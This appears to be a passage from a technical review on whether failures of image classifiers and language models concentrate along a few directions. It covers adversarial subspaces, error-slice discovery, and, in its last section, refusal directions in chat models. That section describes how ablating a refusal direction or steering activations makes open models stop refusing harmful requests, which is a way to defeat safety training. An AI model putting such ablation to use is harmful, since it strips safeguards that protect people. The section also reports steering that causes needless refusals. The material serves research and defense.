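If adversarial perturbations needed special directions, an attacker who could move an image only within a random subspace should fail. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* For each image, they drew a new random subspace V and searched for the best perturbation inside it.

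The success rate turned out to depend on a single number,

ε × (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

X is the whole input space, ε is the largest perturbation allowed, and p is the type of norm that measures it. For ordinary length, p = 2 and q = 2, so the rule uses the square root of the ratio of dimensions. If ε instead limits the change to each pixel value separately, p is infinite and q = 1, so the rule uses the ratio itself. The rule held for both of these norms but only partly for p = 1, where the norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values.

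The formula follows if the margin is linear in the input. An attacker restricted to V can use only the part of the gradient that lies in V. A random subspace with a fraction f of the dimensions contains, on average, a fraction f of the gradient's squared length, or about √f of its length, so the boundary is about 1/√f times as far away. When each pixel value can change by at most ε, the margin can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and a random tenth of the pixel values accounts for about a tenth of that sum.

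For photographs with 150,528 pixel values, equal success requires these budgets relative to an unrestricted attacker:

| Dimensions available | Share of the total | Length needed | Change per pixel value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 15,053 | 10% | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1,505 | 1% | 10 | 100 |
| 151 | 0.1% | 32 | 1,000 |

Suppose that perturbations of length 0.5 fool a network on half of the photographs when the attacker can change every pixel value. If the attacker could only use a random subspace of 1,505 dimensions, the perturbations would need a length of 5 to fool the network on half. Godfrey and colleagues found that the attack's success rate dropped substantially only when the subspace had less than about a tenth of the input's dimensions.

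So an attacker doesn't need to know any special directions, provided the perturbation can be large enough. Such directions can still exist. The formula comes from a model in which exactly one direction matters for each image, and a random subspace works because that direction has a small component in it. This is also why a random push in the toy example had to be about √1,000 times as long as a push along w.

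The results support the control claim for nearly any large subspace. They also give a baseline for judging a proposed failure subspace. If the subspace has a fraction f of the dimensions, an attacker restricted to it should succeed with a perturbation much shorter than 1/√f times the length needed without the restriction. Otherwise, a random subspace of the same dimension would have worked as well.

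The total number of input dimensions also affects how much distortion an attack needs. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, which changes the number of pixels while keeping the content. In a range of networks, the distortion needed to reach a given attack success rate fell as resolution rose.

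Some theorists had predicted this from geometry alone, without assuming any special directions. If the images of a class were spread evenly over the cube of all possible pixel values, and a classifier assigned less than half of the cube to that class, at least 99.3 percent of those images would be misclassified or within a distance of 1 of a misclassified point. By comparison, two random points in a cube with 150,528 dimensions are about 158 apart.

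But real images aren't spread evenly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the region each class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, which makes the theorem's guarantee vacuous for real images. They leave open whether the greater vulnerability comes from geometry and data together or from how networks are built.

### Local dimension and principal components

The work so far concerns which movements cause failure. Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, instead studied where the failing points are. In a flat m-dimensional space, the number of neighbours within a radius grows as the radius to the power m, which allows an estimate of m from distances alone. If rᵢ is the distance from a point to its i-th nearest neighbour and r_k is the largest of the k distances used, then

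local intrinsic dimension ≈ −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ/r_k)).

They computed this at each layer of a network and found higher values for adversarial examples than for ordinary or noisy images. They proposed that adversarial regions have higher local dimension and trained a detector that uses this difference.

The neighbours in the calculation were ordinary images, so the number describes an adversarial example's position relative to ordinary data, not the shape of the failure set. It therefore doesn't show that failing points fill more dimensions than ordinary ones, which would count against the concentration claim. For example, if ordinary points are spread evenly over a plane, the estimate for a point in the plane is 2. Moving that point off the plane by a distance equal to the radius of its neighbourhood makes its distances to the neighbours more alike, which raises the estimate to 6.5 even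 though the data have not gained any dimensions.

The detector was also unreliable. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found that the detector's performance depended heavily on how confidently the network misclassified the adversarial examples. The detector did poorly when trained on examples with a mixture of confidence levels, and it was ineffective on examples made with a different network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) also evaded it on CIFAR-10 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

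Another idea was that adversarial perturbations lie mainly along the principal components with the smallest variance, where natural images hardly vary. The concentration would then be in the perturbations rather than the failing images, which suggests discarding those components before classifying as an easy defence. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed that much of the evidence came from a quirk of MNIST. Its border pixels are nearly always black, so they dominate the smallest components, and attacks change them because nothing prevents it. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference between adversarial and natural images in these components disappeared.

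They then tested the defence by training fully connected networks on only the leading components of the digits. This made the networks somewhat harder to fool, but they were still easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network without the defence.

The gradient calculation explains why the defence is weak. If a fixed network's gradient has a fraction ρ of its squared length in the components that are kept, discarding the rest makes the boundary 1/√ρ times as far away. With 25 components out of 784 and a gradient in a random direction, the factor would be 5.6. But a network trained on those 25 components can use only them to tell the digits apart, so its whole gradient lies within them. An attacker who knows about the defence can therefore search only those components without missing any of the gradient.

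### Features that share directions

Two studies from 2025 offer an explanation for why certain directions are weak. They start from *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the overlaps usually do little harm because few features are active at once. But an adversarial perturbation can activate many features together, with signs chosen so that their small effects add up.

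For example, suppose 2,400 other features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and an attacker can adjust every feature in the input separately. The best perturbation of length 1 changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target. Its effect on the target is √(1 + 2,400 × 0.01) = 5, compared with 1 for a perturbation of the same length that changes only the target feature.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small linear networks that squeeze evidence about k classes through m numbers, with m smaller than k. If W is the matrix that produces those m numbers and u_j and u_k are the directions along which the network reads classes j and k, the best perturbation for turning j into k is proportional to

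Wᵀ(u_k − u_j).

Perturbations found by an ordinary search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When m equalled k and the features no longer had to overlap, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The explanation also accounts for why perturbations transfer between networks. When the input features were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged them differently, and only 5 percent of perturbations transferred. Strong correlations between the features forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent transferred.

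These networks map every input to m numbers, so failure can depend on at most m directions, whatever the network learns. The experiment shows that m does not determine which directions are weak, since two networks with the same m can arrange their features differently and have different weaknesses.

Stevinson and colleagues then narrowed the layer just before the class scores in vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. They compared each perturbation's effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. The strongest correlation came from a poor classifier, though, with 59 percent accuracy compared with 89 percent for ten dimensions. In models without a narrow layer, they used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to cut the number of principal components holding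 95 percent of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, they increased superposition by making the features rarer, and the networks became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

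In ResNet18, a standard photograph classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition directly in such a network. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild activations from a small number of features, on networks with different levels of adversarial training. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but the evidence is indirect because adversarial training may make activations simpler in other ways.

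They also counted active features in the last stage of ResNet18. Ordinary photographs activated 126 features on average, and photographs altered by a strong multi-step attack activated 351. A weaker single-step attack barely changed the number. So a perturbation that is a single direction in pixel space can act through hundreds of features inside the network.

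## Do the ordinary errors of image models line up along a few directions?

Adversarial perturbations are found by deliberate search, but image classifiers also misclassify many unaltered photographs, and these errors tend to cluster. For example, a classifier that learned birds mostly from pictures on grass may do badly on birds over water. Researchers call such a cluster an *error slice*. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines it as a group of inputs whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a set amount and which is coherent enough for people to interpret. If a single direction separated these groups from the images a model classifies correctly, that direction would be a natural candidate for a failure subspace.

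### One direction per class

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for exactly such a direction. They use CLIP, a separate model that turns both images and captions into vectors in one shared space, so that a photograph of a cat and the words "a photo of a cat" get similar vectors. For the class "cat", the method works like this:

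1. Run the classifier on cat photographs from outside its training set. It gets nearly all its training images right, so those would supply few errors.
2. Compute the CLIP vector of each photograph, standardise each coordinate, and scale the vector to length one.
3. Train a linear support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from both groups, to separate the correct cases from the errors. Its score is w·x + b, which is negative when it predicts an error.
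4. Take −w, which is at a right angle to the boundary, as the failure direction.
5. Embed a plain caption r, "a photo of a cat", and many detailed captions c. The best description of the failures is the caption for which c − r, scaled to length one, lies furthest along −w.
6. Rotate r slightly towards −w and give the result to an image generator that accepts CLIP vectors. This should produce harder cats.

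On CIFAR-10, the method described the hard cats as white cats on grass. The classifier did worst on images generated towards −w, better on images generated from the plain caption, and best on images generated towards w. This is some evidence for the control claim, although the shift is made in CLIP's space and affects the classifier only through the generated image.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the method could find weaknesses they had planted. They trained a network to judge age from faces, using four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33 percent of the test images but 89 percent of those the SVM flagged as errors. A second test used CIFAR-100, which has 20 categories with five types of object in each. They removed three quarters of the training images of one type per category, such as beavers from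 the aquatic mammals. The depleted type appeared in the top caption in 80 percent of categories, and in one of the top two in 95 percent. Guessing would give 20 and 40 percent.

The gains from retraining were modest:

| Change to the training data | Accuracy on the hard groups | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Double the weight of flagged faces | 56.8% to 59.0% (young men), 54.2% to 56.8% (old women) | 79.5% to 79.6% |
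| Add 100 real images per CIFAR-100 category, chosen with the SVM | Rose more than with random images | 69.6% to 72.0% (71.2% with random images) |
| Add 100 generated images per CIFAR-10 class, from the hard captions | Rose more than with images from plain captions | 79.1% to 77.8% |

Doubling the weight of every image of an old woman or a young man, using the true labels to identify them, did only slightly better than the first row. So the method had found the right faces, and reweighting itself limited the improvement.

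These directions are in CLIP's embedding space, not that of the classifier that fails. When Jain and colleagues used the classifier's own last hidden layer instead, the SVM's output added little to the classifier's confidence. Captions derived from a ResNet-18's errors also identified ImageNet photographs that were hard for a larger ResNet and for a vision transformer, almost as well as captions made for those networks. So the directions seem to describe what is hard about a dataset at least as much as how a particular network fails.

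### How much one property decides

A property can be much more common among errors than among other images without determining which images fail. A version of the redraw test can measure how well the property predicts failure. It replaces a failing image with a random image that shares the property and checks whether the new image also fails.

In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) use a score that equals this. They describe each image by the features in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network, because people find such features easier to recognise. For each class they keep the 20 features that carry the most information about errors, then fit a decision tree that makes at most three comparisons per image, each between one feature and a threshold. The tree sorts the images into groups, and the score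 is the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of all the errors.

One of their trees covers purses and has a single question, whether a feature that responds to buckles is weak. A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies 31 percent of ImageNet's purses overall and 42 percent of those where the feature is weak, a group that contains 64 percent of the errors. The table compares these figures with approximate values for two of Jain and colleagues' examples, calculated from their published accuracies and error shares. In the X-ray example, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs, and the property is whether the beam passed from front to back, as is common for patients too ill to stand.

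| Images | Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Swap within the group still fails | Swap with any image fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purses | Buckle feature is weak | 42% | 21% | 34% | 31% |
| Faces, judged for age | Old woman or young man | 45% | 9% | 34% | 21% |
| X-rays without fluid | Beam from front to back | 18% | 9% | 14% | 13% |

If the property alone determined failure, the fifth column would be 100 percent, but it is only 34 percent even for the planted weakness in the face data. The SVM's score contains more information than these yes/no labels, so a failure direction may predict errors better, but it is also far from determining them. On the X-rays, the SVM flagged 28 percent of images as errors when the network had misclassified only 13 percent, so the network had classified more than half of the flagged images correctly.

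Some of the missing information lies in other properties. Waterbirds, a standard test set, consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and most training images have the matching background. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that its network still classified about 80 percent of land birds on water correctly. In one group that the network got wrong, it had also wrongly predicted that the birds were medium-sized, and about 94 percent of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. Failure in that group depends on the bird's apparent size as well as the background.

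### One direction or several groups

Like the other linear methods for pass/fail labels, an SVM can return only one direction, so finding one direction per class is a consequence of the method. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a class may have several important failure modes. How well the direction predicts errors on new images does depend on the data, and this accuracy rose as they strengthened the planted bias in the face data.

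*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) compared failure directions with its own clustering method and with Domino, an earlier one, on classes with several planted groups. The *FACTS* method trains a network with a heavy penalty on large weights, which pushes it to rely on backgrounds, and then clusters each class using that network's outputs and CLIP vectors. The usual measure is Precision@10. It matches each true group to the best-fitting group that a method finds, takes the ten images the method places most firmly in that found group, and averages the share that belong to the true group.

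| Dataset | Planted groups per class | Failure directions | Domino | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA, hair colour | 1 in one class, 0 in the other | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NICO++, three strengths of bias | 5 | 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.56 to 0.62 |

The score of 0.19, though a drop, is almost the highest possible with a single direction. A single direction gives one list of ten images per class. If five groups don't overlap, their shares of that list add up to at most 1, so the average can't exceed 0.2. A score of 0.19 means that about 95 percent of the listed images must have come from the planted groups. The experiment shows that one ranked list can't separate five groups, which is weaker than showing that one direction can't predict the errors.

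The number of groups can also differ from the number of failure directions. Suppose a network recognises birds only by the grass behind them. Birds on rock, over water and in dim light would form separate clusters, yet one coordinate, the amount of grass, would decide all the failures. But in NICO++ each of the other backgrounds is typical of some other class. If water pushes the network towards one wrong label and rock towards another, failure depends on several coordinates. A tester could tell these cases apart by adding directions one at a time and measuring how much each improves the prediction of errors on new images, which Precision@10 doesn't measure.

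Decision trees allow more than one group per class, but setting a tree's maximum depth also limits how many features it can use. A tree with at most three splits on any path can use no more than seven features, however many matter. Singla and colleagues intend their rules to guide engineers rather than to predict failures, and a short list suits that purpose.

*Fibres of Failure* (Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2018) finds failure modes with *Mapper*, an algorithm from topology that uses neither straight boundaries nor a fixed tree. The paper describes each image by four numbers: the true digit, the probability the network gives to the true digit, the probability it gives to its own answer, and the first principal component. Mapper cuts the range of each number into overlapping intervals and clusters the images in each combination of intervals by their activations. It then links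 any two clusters that share an image. The paper counts tightly linked groups of clusters with many errors as failure modes.

Carlsson and colleagues found 39 failure modes in one network trained on the MNIST digits, but almost all the images in them had been deliberately corrupted. The network classified 99.05 percent of clean test images correctly, which left only 95 errors in 10,000, so they made a second copy of the test set with random pixels flipped. Accuracy on that copy fell to about 40 percent. The failure groups contained 4,937 images in total on average, of which only about ten were clean. The number of groups also depends on the researchers' choices. The true digit is one of the four numbers used to form the groups, which ensures that no group mixes digits, so errors on all ten digits produce at least ten groups. Repeating the analysis on five subsets of the data gave 37 to 41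 groups, but any two of those subsets shared three quarters of their images.

Carlsson and colleagues could still use the groups to correct some of the network's errors. They trained a linear classifier to recognise each group and, whenever an image matched one, replaced the network's answer with that group's true digit. In cross-validation on clean and noisy images together, accuracy rose from 69.4 to 75.8 percent. With fresh noise it rose from 41.1 to 60.5 percent, but this larger gain is probably overstated because they added the noise to the same digits.

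### How many of the groups are real

Clustering produces groups even when the data have no real ones, so some of the groups may be accidents. One check is whether a method can find weaknesses planted in a model. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. In each, a model did badly on a known group of inputs because the group was rare, broke a correlation in the training data, or had unreliable labels. Domino fits a mixture of Gaussians jointly to the inputs' vectors, the true labels and the model's predictions. It found the known group in 36 percent of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

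Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studied errors that nobody had deliberately introduced. They showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students, who described where an object detector seemed to fail. The researchers then collected new photographs matching each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that type of object. They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

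| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Groups from Domino | 73% |
| Groups from PlaneSpot, another clustering method | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Groups that looked coherent were no more likely to be real. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the student's description, 60 percent of descriptions of groups from the two clustering methods were correct, compared with 61 percent for those methods overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that methods built to find errors pick out the failing members of a group that the model mostly handles well. A method might collect every missed giraffe behind a fence and leave out the many that the detector found. For three quarters of the groups, the three students who saw the same photographs did not all describe the same thing.

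Newer methods do better on benchmarks. For *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had experts define 42 kinds of error in object detection and segmentation, such as missing a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Their method uses a language model to describe possible weaknesses and a vision-language model to score how well each object fits each description. It keeps a description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. On the detection errors, 74 percent of its 102 groups matched an expert-defined group, and it recovered 90 percent of the experts' groups. HiBug2, which searches through combinations of tags, produced 3,666 groups, of which 36 percent matched. A language model judged the matches. The benchmark also replaces all errors outside the defined groups with correct answers, which removes the scattered mistakes most likely to create false groups, so the figures may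 be lower on raw data.

Konforti and colleagues built CB-SLICE for *concept bottleneck models*, which predict named properties such as size or wing colour and then compute the label from those alone. CB-SLICE clusters the misclassified images by their predicted properties. The table gives results for both methods on the same type of network. "Top ten" is Precision@10, and "whole group" is the share of the found group that belongs to the matching true group.

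| Dataset | Top ten, Domino | Top ten, CB-SLICE | Whole group, Domino | Whole group, CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Pairs of digits | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The whole-group comparison favours CB-SLICE, which looks only at errors, while Domino's groups also include images that the network got right. Domino's 0.62 on Waterbirds is well below the 1.0 that Yenamandra and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues searched for groups in data with the same bias as the training set, where land birds on water are rare. The official validation set doesn't have that bias, so it contains many more examples of the groups a method is supposed to find. Someone testing a network on a new dataset usually has few such examples, as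 Konforti and colleagues did.

Failure directions and Domino also inherit CLIP's errors. *From What to How* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for components inside CLIP that made it confidently match images to the wrong class. It found 76 cases involving words with several meanings, 78 involving compound nouns, 57 involving spurious correlations and 21 involving text visible in the picture. If CLIP confuses two properties, a direction in its space may be unable to separate them, and the caption may name the wrong one.

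Models that answer questions about pictures have no fixed list of classes, so there is no obvious set of directions to fit. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind failure directions) instead uses reinforcement learning to generate questions that a given model gets wrong. As training continues, the questions move towards finer visual details and new combinations of skills. This can uncover weaknesses that nobody thought to list, but anyone fitting a failure subspace to the results would first have to reweight the questions to match those that users ask.

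## How many directions control whether a language model refuses harmful requests?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a trained model may still answer a request it should refuse or refuse a harmless one. Refusal is the best-studied case of the control claim, partly because it is easy to see from the text whether a model has refused. Published counts of the directions involved still range from one to at least five. Much of the disagreement arises because some researchers count the directions needed to control refusal, while others count the directions that can each control it alone.

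### One direction is enough

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean activation on 128 harmful ones, at many layers and token positions. From the resulting directions, they kept the one that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects. When they removed the activations' component along this *refusal direction*, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. When they added the direction instead, the models refused even harmless instructions, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous.

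Removing a direction is a more informative test than adding it. In the variant with 50 separate triggers, adding a direction caused failure on almost every input, but removing it prevented very few failures. Passing both tests is therefore better evidence that a direction controls the behaviour than passing only the addition test.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, use the two tests to define *steering dimensionality*. A behaviour has steering dimensionality t if t directions are enough to produce and suppress it reliably, fewer give weaker control, and more add little. They tried one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For refusals that result from safety training, one direction was enough in both models.

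Five directions did not reliably control refusals when an instruction told the model to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Removing them had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent. The directions for safety refusals also had little effect here, so they do not control refusal in general. However, Wang and colleagues took their directions from standard decompositions of activation differences, and a search that optimises directions for their effect might find five that work.

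### Many different directions also work

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to train refusal directions that pass both the addition and removal tests while changing the model's answers to harmless requests as little as possible. In seven models, removing the trained direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by about 40 percent less on average than removing the difference-of-means direction.

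Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. A *cone* here is the set of all weighted sums of some perpendicular directions, with no negative weights. Negative weights are excluded because reversing a direction that promotes refusal would suppress it. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and this happened sooner in smaller models.

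Refusal could depend on a single coordinate even if a five-dimensional cone of directions passes both tests. In the threshold example, where a point fails when w·x exceeds 3, there are five perpendicular directions that each have a cosine of 0.45 with w, and every direction in their cone has at least that cosine. Adding 13.4 units of any direction in the cone has at least the same effect as adding 6w. Removing any one of these directions from the failing points prevents at least 80 percent of the failures, because most of those points are only just past the threshold. The same geometry let Tramèr and colleagues find dozens of adversarial directions for one image.

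Wollschläger and colleagues also propose a stricter criterion than perpendicularity, because removing one of two perpendicular directions at an early layer can still affect the other by changing what later layers compute. They call two directions *representationally independent* if removing either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer they examine. They found several such directions that affected refusal, though those found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one.

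They conclude that refusal has several independent mechanisms. They may be right, but two independent directions could also contribute to the same coordinate later in the network. In the threshold example, two perpendicular directions can each contain half of w's squared length. Removing one leaves the coordinate along the other unchanged, and removing both eliminates w completely. Meeting the criterion shows that neither direction acts through the other, but not that they affect the decision separately.

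In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing information and of requests for things a model cannot do. The directions differed, typically having cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. But adding almost any of them to the activations of three models produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The effects differed mainly in the style of refusal. For example, some directions produced moral objections, and others produced statements that the model is not human.

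At the strengths in their main comparison, the models refused nearly everything, which would hide many differences. Gemma 2 9B refused at least 92 percent of both harmful and harmless requests whichever direction they added. Removal separated the directions much more clearly:

| Model | Refusals that ended after removing one category's direction | Refusals that ended after removing a direction from all categories |
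|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 to 14% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14 to 39% | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 1 to 74% | 87% |

A shared component would explain this pattern. Suppose each of 11 directions is an equal mixture of one shared direction and one private direction, so that any two have a cosine of 0.5. Removing one of them halves the average coordinate along the shared direction, which may not be enough to change the answer. Removing the average of all 11 cuts that coordinate by 92 percent, because the private parts largely cancel in the average. Joad and colleagues found a similar structure with sparse autoencoders, in which the categories shared a small core of features and also had many features specific to a style or subject.

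### What safety training adds

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, measured the directions that training changes. They took Llama 3.1 8B, which already refused plainly harmful requests, and trained it further to refuse *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of its answers to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

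At each layer, they fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it:

activation after ≈ W × (activation before) + b.

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I. The singular vectors of W − I therefore give the directions along which training changed the activations, ranked by the size of the change. Pan and colleagues counted how many of these directions were needed to account for a chosen share of the sum of the squared singular values. With ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, one direction was enough in each of the first ten layers. The number peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. With training on pairs of better and worse answers, the number kept rising through the last layer.

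In later layers, the largest direction predicted refusal about as accurately as a direction fitted to predict it. Removing the largest direction at layer 25 eliminated the trained model's ability to refuse. Smaller directions had narrower roles. At layer 14, one responded to fictional or hypothetical settings and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks. Removing a third direction eliminated the learned refusal of one family of jailbreaks but not of others.

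These results suggest that several coordinates in the middle layers affect a decision that is nearly one-dimensional in later layers. The number of directions may also reflect the training data, which mixed a few known families of jailbreaks with harmless requests. Pan and colleagues expect more varied data to produce more directions. Their method also misses abilities the model had before the extra training. If the model already recognised toxic language, for example, W − I need not contain a direction for that.

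### Why overlap does not predict side effects

If different kinds of refusal share directions, changing one may change the others. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2026) tests whether geometry predicts these side effects in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It covers categories of refusal and of jailbreak, as well as *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It reports side effects only between categories of the same behaviour, such as from one kind of refusal to another, so it does not show whether changing refusal alters sycophancy.

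Sharma and colleagues represented each category with a two-dimensional subspace. For refusal, they gave the model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies, and applied principal component analysis to the differences in activations. Before comparing subspaces, they removed the two components that correlated most with the model's decision. Otherwise, every category would have looked similar because they all ended in a refusal.

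*Principal angles* measure how closely two subspaces align. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, and the second is the smallest such angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair. The overlap score is the average of the squared cosines of these two angles. It is 1 for identical planes and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5, and two random planes in 4,096 dimensions score about 0.0005. The overlap between refusal categories averaged 0.67 in Llama 3 8B, 0.33 in Mistral 7B and 0.27 in Gemma 2 9B.

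To measure side effects, they removed one category's subspace from the activations and recorded how much every category's margin changed. The margin is the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". On average, the effect on other categories was more than 90 percent as large as the effect on the category itself. Removing random planes had effects at least 147 times smaller.

But the overlap score was a poor guide to which categories would affect each other. Its correlation with the size of the side effect was 0.43 in Llama, 0.21 in Mistral and 0.16 in Gemma, so it accounts for between 3 and 18 percent of the variation. Results for Gemma on a set of real jailbreak prompts include some striking mismatches:

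| Categories A and B | Overlap | Change in B's margin after removing A | Change in A's margin after removing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, disinformation | 0.02 | −3.74 | +0.58 |
| Sexual content, violence | 0.09 | −3.89 | −2.65 |
| Hate speech, non-violent crime | 0.49 | +0.77 | +0.55 |
| Illegal goods, other illegal acts | 0.68 | −0.14 | +0.94 |

A change of −3.74 reduces the odds of "REFUSE" over "COMPLY" by a factor of about 42. This change occurred between two categories that barely overlap, while the pair with the most overlap hardly affected each other. Overlap also could not have explained the first row because it is the same in both directions, whereas the side effects differ.

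Removing the subspace for sexual content lowered the margin of all eight categories by similar amounts, between 3.7 and 4.2. So the effect depended mostly on which subspace was removed and very little on which category was tested. A single shared decision direction w would produce this pattern. Suppose category A's subspace contains w and category B's subspace is perpendicular to A's. Removing B's subspace would change nothing, but removing A's would change the margin for every request, including those in B, even though the two subspaces don't overlap.

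Sharma and colleagues give a similar explanation. In their main results, side effects tend to be larger when the removed subspace lies at a small angle to the decision directions. But in an appendix on models with 24 to 70 billion parameters, they report stronger side effects at larger angles in several models, so the exact relationship remains unclear. The weak correlation with overlap may come partly from their method, because they calculate overlap after taking out the decision directions, while the subspaces they remove from the model still contain those directions.

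Removing more directions made the side effects worse. In Gemma, removing one direction per category changed that category's margin by 2.1 and the others by 1.2 on average. Removing two raised these changes to 4.3 and 3.8. Removing three left the change in the intended category about the same, at 4.2, but raised the average change in the others to 5.1.

### Projection as a protection

A model that one direction can control is easy to misuse if its weights are public. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) proposed projecting a model's internal vectors onto fewer dimensions, to leave less linear structure for steering to exploit. One version applies a random projection, which roughly preserves distances, to part of the attention calculation in every layer. The other adds, after one layer, a *bottleneck* that compresses each activation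 into half as many numbers and expands it again. Both need further training.

They then steered the models the wrong way, away from refusal on harmful requests and towards it on harmless ones. Without steering, the original models refused 92 to 99 percent of harmful requests and at most 1 percent of harmless ones. With steering, the refusal rates were:

| Model | Harmful, original | Harmful, random projection | Harmful, bottleneck | Harmless, original | Harmless, random projection | Harmless, bottleneck |
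|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3% | 94% | 95% | 100% | 63% | 30% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 41% | 90% | 82% | 62% | 55% | 41% |
| Qwen2 7B | 11% | 89% | 23% | 91% | 76% | 74% |

The random projection restored most refusals of harmful requests in all three models, while the bottleneck restored few in Qwen2. With either version, the models' behaviour on harmless requests was far from normal. Some of the benefit for Llama came from the additional training, which raised its refusal rate to between 55 and 66 percent without any projection. In the other two models, training alone helped little or made things worse.

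The random projection also made the Llama model perform very badly at writing database queries, summarising conversations and solving school mathematics problems. The bottleneck version scored close to the original model on several such tests.

It is less clear that the protection comes from having fewer dimensions. Teo and colleagues' theoretical argument uses a bound on how flexibly linear classifiers can fit data. The bound grows with the square root of the dimension, so halving the dimension lowers it by only 29 percent, and a linear classifier in 2,048 dimensions can still separate a few hundred prompts perfectly. They also show that harmful and harmless prompts no longer form separate clusters in a plot of the first two principal components, but the decisive direction can rank far below the second component, as it does in the threshold example. A stricter test would be to train directions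 with gradients and see whether they still control the protected models.

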